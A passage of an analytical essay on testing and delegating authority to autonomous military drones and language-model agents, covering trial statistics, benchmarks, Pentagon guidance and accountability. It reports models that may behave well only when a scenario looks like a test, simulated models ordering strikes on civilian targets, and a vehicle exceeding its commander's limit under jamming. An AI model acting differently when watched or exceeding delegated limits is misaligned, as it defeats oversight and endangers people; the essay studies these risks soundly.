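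### What 300 successes would prove

Suppose the drones respond correctly in 300 trials out of 300. Their true failure rate could still be above zero, because a machine that rarely fails will often get through 300 trials by luck. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Testers can look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

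After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate bound, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

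The result applies only to situations like those in the test. Three hundred collapses of the same bridge in different weather are close to one surprise repeated 300 times. Suppose the testers instead run 20 trials of each of 15 kinds of surprise, such as mines, fire and a jackknifed lorry. If the machine either always handles a given kind or never does, 19 of the 20 trials add no information. The machine could then handle all 15 kinds and still fail on up to 18% of the kinds it might meet.

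More varied tests help, but testers can't cover every situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and friendly units can combine in "billions to trillions" of ways. Testers should favour surprises that call for different responses over ones that differ only in appearance.

### What existing evaluations measure

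No published study appears to have used Shattuck's design to test a machine. Schadd and colleagues came close by having Dutch platoon commanders assess how well software had understood a written intent, but they didn't change the situation and compare responses. Other researchers have tested language models on military decisions, and their results are relevant to parts of the problem.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines whether models would choose to attack civilian targets. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 simulated crises, split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. LLaMA-3.1 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o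 in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. These rates did not differ significantly by region.

These figures aren't forecasts of how a military system would behave. Half of the 30 actions were attacks, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and no humans played the same crises for comparison. The agents also had national profiles to follow instead of a commander's intent. But for strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, the average number of civilian deaths Drinkall assigned rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which matters for any long mission. A test of single questions would miss this kind of drift, so testers should also put surprises late in a long run.

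*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. One measure was how often a model's recommendation respected the law of armed conflict when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 31%. Compressing the small model to 4-bit precision to save memory lowered its score to 7.5%. A drone that has to keep working under jamming may need a small, compressed model on board, so testers should use the exact version the drone will carry.

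The large models' scores are less reliable. Three language models graded the answers using checklists from military lawyers, and all three were also among the nine models tested. The gap between large and small models is so wide that this probably doesn't affect that comparison, but differences of a few points between the top models may not mean much.

MA-Bench, published in October 2026, comes closer to testing whether a model grasps what a commander needs. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff reads the higher headquarters' order and other documents and works out the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Twenty models wrote briefs on ten invented crises, and another model graded them against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model got 62% of the requirements right. Across the main group of 16 models, the success rate depended heavily on how much the model had to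 infer:

| Where the answer was | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several facts | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

In one brief, Claude Opus 5 listed a hostile regime's weaknesses and separately called for publishing evidence of its killings. The commander's approach was based on the idea that protecting civilians would weaken the regime, but Claude did not explain how. At the river, a model with the same flaw might report the collapse and the column's route without connecting them.

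The 33% is hard to interpret without a human score. Planners graded briefs but wrote none, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one, according to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. The researchers also limited briefs to 3,000 words, and models scored higher without the limit, so some omissions were due to lack of space. Finally, the situation never changes after the model has read the documents, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could depart from its orders at the right moment.

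*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested something like the blocked mission in a non-military setting. Agents had to solve problems by combining functions from a set of more than four thousand, some of which suddenly stopped working. The agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans. The models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better. The test also only required agents to find another route to a goal they already had.

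A test of intent should also count refusals and cut-off responses as failures, because a model that refuses at 04:30 leaves the drones at the wreck, as does one that misunderstands the order. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios in WARBENCH, and a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in MA-Bench.

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) describes running dozens of agents to hunt for underpriced computer hardware, and says they work within his intent even when he can't be reached. This is an anecdote about a hobby, and he gives no record of how often the agents got it wrong. His advice on judging agents is more useful. He recommends looking at results task by task, because Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An average score would hide such failures,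 and so would a test that left out easy surprises because the machine had handled hard ones.

### The Pentagon's test guidance

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook covers testing during development, while *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for later operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. A requirement that drones "act within the commander's intent" would have all three faults unless someone also recorded what the commander expected in particular cases.

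Several methods would fit the adapted experiment, including human performance standards, which base a machine's pass mark on how trained people perform the same job. The Department of Defense cautions that suitable standards may not exist. Shattuck's 32 episodes provide little evidence for setting a standard for acting on intent, so an army would first have to test more of its own officers.

Cognitive instrumentation means recording what happens inside the system between its sensors and its actions, so that testers can trace an error to perception, reasoning or decision-making. In the river example, a log might show that the software labelled the wreck correctly but never updated the column's route. Such records would also help testers tell whether the system made the right choice for the right reason or by coincidence. The guidebook acknowledges that tools for this are lacking and that the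 logs may not be enough to explain an AI component.

With task-based certification, testers approve a system for particular tasks and add more as evidence accumulates, much as people gain qualifications during training. An army could certify the drones to look for another crossing while they have no communications link before it certified them to choose the column's route. This limits the damage from overconfidence, but it is an imperfect fit for intent, because commanders rely on intent most in situations that the certified tasks don't cover.

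The guidebook also discusses missions that change after a system enters service. American crews learned to drop the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, on moving vehicles. If an autonomous system has to adapt without a crew, its testers will probably have to prove that the adaptation works. The X-62A flights showed that machine-learned pilots could stay within preset limits, but an unplanned use may need new ones.

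### How a machine can pass without understanding

Three of the 17 matches in Shattuck's experiment were coincidences, and machines can produce coincidental matches too. Suppose the drones' software labels the collapsed bridge "target lost" and starts a standard search pattern that happens to pass over the centre bridge and the ford. The drones would go where the commander wanted, even though the software never took the column into account. Testers can expose this by giving the software two reports that differ in one fact, such as whether the column has turned back, because the search pattern would be the same for both.

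A machine may also behave well only when a situation looks like a test. Language models sometimes remark that they are probably being evaluated, and a tidy report in which every detail matters is an obvious clue. Shattuck avoided a similar problem by not telling the company commanders what he was studying. Testers could place the surprise within hours of ordinary flight data, with irrelevant messages and sensor faults, and compare the results with those from the tidy version. If the drones do worse in the realistic version, the model might have recognised the tidy version as a test, or the extra data might have made the task harder. Testers would therefore need to vary how much the scenario looks like a test separately from how much irrelevant data it contains. Equal results would be reassuring, but the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

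Enemies are harder to allow for, because they don't choose situations at random. The 1% bound applies only if the mission's surprises come from the same pool as the test's. An enemy who discovers a trick that works on the drones can use it every time. For example, an enemy who knew that the drones leave a collapsed bridge could stretch dark cloth across an intact one to make it look like a gap from above. The drones would then send the column to the ford, where the enemy was waiting. They would have understood the intent and done what the commander wanted if the bridge collapsed, but they would have been wrong that it had.

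The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. For the river crossing, a team could have a week, a copy of the drones' software and a modest budget for cloth and paint. The team should report what it tried and how much effort it took to cause each failure, because a failure rate means little when testers choose the hardest cases. If the team finds no failures, it has shown only that the drones can withstand what it tried in a week, and a real enemy may have longer.

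## Deciding what to delegate and who answers for it

A commander can learn from test results roughly how often a machine will get something wrong, but not which mistakes are acceptable or who should answer for them. Armies settle those questions for human subordinates through mission command, but military writers disagree about whether it can also cover machines.

### Is mission command only for people?

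Bunker (2020) argues in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control). Machines don't feel love, fear or camaraderie, and they don't understand honour or self-sacrifice. According to a summary by AUSA, the Army association that published the paper, Bunker adds that the theorists behind the doctrine never imagined armed robots.

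That is probably true, but some parts of the doctrine may still work for machines. When Bunker assesses the principles one by one, he rules out only mutual trust. He thinks machines can accept risk, and he answers "yes and no" for commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative.

A drone doesn't need to feel camaraderie to leave a fallen bridge. Its lack of emotion matters more in decisions about killing. A soldier might spare a frightened conscript who was about to surrender, but a machine would do so only if its designers had prepared it for that situation.

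Curtis Michael, a U.S. Air Force major, reached a different conclusion. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), he recommends applying mission command principles to these weapons because the principles keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. He cites a survey in which soldiers who direct air strikes considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. Those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer drones, so people's trust in a machine may grow with use, though the trust can't be mutual.

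### Tested confidence instead of trust

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on that one-way confidence. Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control", in which an operator supervises the machine and can step in. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this gives an enemy a link to attack. They propose that the commander delegate authority through a statement of intent, and that the machine act within limits that testers have certified.

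In a hypothetical example, a wounded soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air. The commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it once the message arrives.

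Hepworth and colleagues use this story to revise Bunker's verdicts. They answer yes for commander's intent and mission orders, and a qualified yes for shared understanding and initiative. But they invented the vehicle's good judgement along with the tree, so the story isn't strong enough evidence for these revisions.

It also shows how an enemy with a jammer can increase the vehicle's authority. The vehicle exceeds the commander's limit because it has lost contact, much as American doctrine would expect of a lieutenant. That hardly matters when the excess is two percentage points of journey time, but if an armed vehicle treated a ban on firing without permission in the same way, jamming would lift the ban.

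### A commander who owns every risk

Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, wants the military to treat agents as subordinates, but he accepts that they can't share the blame. An army can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails. It can take an agent off the mission, but the agent has no career to lose and, legally, no guilty mind. So the commander has to answer for everything the agents do, including tasks they gave one another.

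This prevents anyone from avoiding responsibility by blaming a machine, but commanders may then answer for things they couldn't have prevented. Punishing a commander won't fix a hidden flaw in the drones' software. According to *Command Responsibility* (2021), commanders must be able to understand what an autonomous weapon can and can't do, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. Without these abilities, commanders who own the risk can do little about it except take the blame.

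Nichols also warns that agents can fail together because they may share the same model. Suppose 100 lieutenants each mishandle one situation in 100, independently. When they all face the same situation, on average one will get it wrong. If 100 drones have the same average failure rate but share every weakness, they will all handle 99 situations correctly and all fail in the hundredth. An army can usually recover from one bad decision, but it might not recover from 100 made at once.

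He would start by having about six officers each command a unit of agents with ten human staff for a year. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not carry out physical attacks. They would record model versions, orders, the tasks agents issued and every human intervention. These precautions are sensible, but he admits that his hobby doesn't translate to combat.

### Authority as constraints and weights

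Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University want to build the commander's authority into the software through a proposal called SYNTHComm, short for synthesized command and control. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a version with mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates and decision logs for auditors. Breaking Defense published a more mathematical version, *Synthesized Command & Control*, in May 2026.

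That version divides a system's behaviour, A(*f*), by how quickly it changes. Slow components represent lasting things such as the commander's intent, and fast ones reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each component according to the mission's priorities and risks, and the result, S(*f*), is what the system does.

At the river, designers might damp the fast components so that glare on the water doesn't draw the drones away. The same setting could also damp the drones' response to the bridge collapsing, which is sudden too. The weights can change with context, but someone must then specify in advance which sudden events deserve a strong response. Weights can also turn a prohibition into a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, as Lockheed's reward did with the altitude floor.

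Annett and Giordano report no tests, and their article defines S(*f*) both as the system's behaviour and as supervisory constraints, so engineers couldn't yet build from it. Their criticism of the current practice of asking a human to approve each strike is stronger. They argue that this approval comes too late, because by then software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets.

### When human judgment no longer explains the outcome

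The philosopher Jovana Davidovic starts from a similar worry but doubts that better design can fix it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers language-model agents that combine intelligence or manage a battle in lethal operations. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) She argues that four features make these agents useful and also displace human judgment:

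- Initiative: the agent decides when it needs more data, which sensors to use and when to consult a person. Even if designers write rules for when it must ask, a language model has to interpret the rules.
- Interpretation: the agent reconciles conflicting reports, such as a drone's count of vehicles and a patrol's description of a small convoy. People can't easily find out how it reached its answer.
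- Goal-orientedness: told to maintain air superiority over a sector, the agent creates its own sub-goals and reorders them as events change. In doing so, it reinterprets what the commander wanted.
- Dynamic memory: the agent may raise its threat estimate because similar radar data once preceded an ambush. It can then respond differently to two situations that look identical to a commander, who may not know whether it had better information or made a mistake.

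In Davidovic's terms, these features transfer two kinds of authority from people to the agent. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority is the right and obligation to form the beliefs those choices depend on.

She then proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgment must be a key part of both explaining and justifying why an army struck one target and not another. Both depend largely on how the intelligence was selected and combined. If an agent did that work, she argues, human judgment is no longer part of the explanation, even if a person approved the strike. She concludes that armies can't justifiably use such agents for this work in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

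Davidovic considers three objections, one of which is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She accepts that humans needn't make every decision, but replies that judgment can be too far removed from an outcome to explain it. Once the agent has created sub-goals and revised them based on its memory, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's would be enough to explain the outcome.

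Davidovic thinks people could not supervise the agent as it works without another AI system, because it processes too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow. They would then be judging whether the supervising system worked properly rather than whether the target was legitimate.

The remaining objection is that a human still makes the final decision to strike. She compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that proved the alibi. The prosecutor made the decision to charge, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

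Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends better testing, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. She also wants governments to stop relying on human approval where it has no real effect, because this reliance distracts from measures that might work.

### The same argument applied to a lieutenant

An intelligence officer also takes initiative, interprets reports, breaks down goals and draws on memory. A commander who approves a strike based on that officer's summary is in the same position as the prosecutor in Davidovic's example, where a human hides the evidence. The example shows that a final decision can be nearly meaningless when someone else selects the facts, but it doesn't show that a machine would select them worse than a person would.

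Davidovic could reply that a human judgment still explains the outcome in the officer's case, although it isn't the commander's. An investigator can question the officer, and the army can punish negligence. This difference is real, but it concerns who can answer for the outcome more than how faithfully subordinates follow the commander's intent. Shattuck's experiment showed that human subordinates aren't especially good at following intent.

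A second officer can reread the thirty reports behind a colleague's summary, but nobody can reread the output of thousands of sensors. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest for agents that process more data than people can check.

It is weaker for the drones at the river. The natural explanation for why they went to the ford is that the commander told them the column had to cross and that the ford would do. The commander's judgment is still a key part of that explanation, even though the drones chose when to leave. A written purpose can therefore preserve human judgment when the machine's own choices are few and easy to review.

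### The rules on human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, sets American policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. Michael noted that the directive's earlier version left that phrase undefined. The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones, although a wrong report from one could send a column into water too deep to cross.

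On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a public revision. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worries that a hurried revision could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

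Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that the memorandum puts accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) describes commanders as personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. This accountability is much narrower than in Nichols's account, where the commander answers for everything.

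The Pentagon wants to use agents more widely. Davidovic quotes its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which calls for developing them for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

In United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, the nonbinding negotiating draft of 18 December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure compliance with international law. Davidovic sees growing agreement that people may exercise this judgment before deployment, which could allow a commander to set limits in advance. But the draft's wording leaves open how specific those limits must be.

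On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems for the whole American military (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still a concept. In his memo, Hegseth asks for a path to it by 1 October 2027, and a Senate bill proposes a similar command under another name, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported further planning on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such a command could make responsibility harder to trace, since one organisation might choose the software and another write the commander's intent.

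### Tracing a failure to a decision

Suppose the drones report that the ford is usable, and the first lorry sinks. The commander remains responsible, but other people may have to answer for decisions of their own:

| What the records show | Who else has to answer |
|---|---|
| The staff gave the drones the wrong weight for the lorries | The staff |
| The drone reported the ford without inspecting it, despite the order | The developers and whoever certified the software |
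| Operators loaded a version that nobody had tested | The operators and whoever approved the change |
| The drone sent pictures of a deep stretch, but the column drove in anyway | The column's commander |

An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the drones record what they detected, what they sent and which rule they applied. If the only copy of these records were lost with the drones in the river, the army would probably blame the commander by default.

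### Matching freedom of action to risk

Hepworth and colleagues credit S. K. Devitt with the idea of "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave in case they can't speak for themselves. A commander who expects jamming is in a similar position. The following procedure produces such instructions:

1. List the actions separately. A drone that may leave its post without permission need not have the same freedom to fire.

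2. Set a ceiling for each action, based on reversibility and harm. The machine may act alone if it can undo the action and the likely harm is small. If the action can't be undone but would cost only equipment, the commander sets an allowance. If the action could kill or injure someone, a person decides each time, or authorises it beforehand within narrow limits.

3. Lower the ceiling if the test record is poor. The tests must cover the same software version and the same kind of decision. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* weighs certification of weapons against human control, but here a good record only lets the machine use the freedom that the second step allows.

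4. Consider the link. If an answer would arrive in time, the machine asks before doing anything costly. If the link fails, it may act up to the ceiling but never beyond it, so an enemy can't give it more authority by jamming.

5. Name the person who approved each permission, and record it.

Assuming a good test record, the river crossing might look like this:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Worst likely harm | With a link | Without a link |
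|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send three drones away from the fallen bridge | Yes, within minutes | They miss something at the bridge | Ask, but start moving | Leave after trying to call for two minutes |
| Sacrifice a drone to get a report through | No | A lost drone | Ask first | Do it, up to the limit of three |
| Send the column into the ford | Not once a lorry is in the water | Soldiers drown | The column's commander decides | The column's commander decides |
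| Enter airspace where crewed aircraft may be flying | Not after a collision | An aircrew dies | Ask first | Stay out |

In the third row, the drones should send pictures of the ford and mark any stretch they couldn't inspect. Otherwise, the column's commander, like the prosecutor, would be deciding without a fact that could change the decision.

If testers have never tried the software with both a broken link and a broken bridge, the commander should lower the ceiling in the first row. The drones could then follow a fixed instruction to send one drone to each of the other crossings.

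### An armed drone at the ford

Now suppose drone 1 carries a missile. It reaches the ford at 04:40, with the link to the commander still down, and finds six people unloading long tubes from a pickup truck. They could be a mortar crew waiting for the column, or farm workers with irrigation pipes.

Attacking would serve the intent, because mortar fire could stop the column from crossing. But an attack would kill people and couldn't be undone, so under the procedure the drone holds its fire and sends its pictures to the column. The column's commander may order an attack only if the drones' commander delegated that authority before launch, so the drones' commander must also specify in the order whether to delegate it.

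If the six people are a mortar crew, this restraint may let them kill soldiers whom the drone could have saved. But suppose a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good. The drone would then need to be more than 99% sure, and supporting that confidence would take about 300 flawless trials on similar cases. Few armies are likely to have that many realistic trials involving people at a ford who may or may not be combatants.

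A commander can still authorise some attacks in advance. Michael describes Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air and is designed to attack enemy air defences. At the river, the commander might authorise drone 1 to attack one type of air-defence radar, within a marked area, until 06:00. The commander's judgment about the target would then help explain the attack, and that arguably meets Davidovic's minimum test. The drone would not be authorised to attack the people with the tubes, however strongly it inferred that doing so would help the column.

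The drone may still use the intent to decide against an authorised attack. If the column has turned back, the drone should not attack the radar unless the order gives another reason to destroy it.
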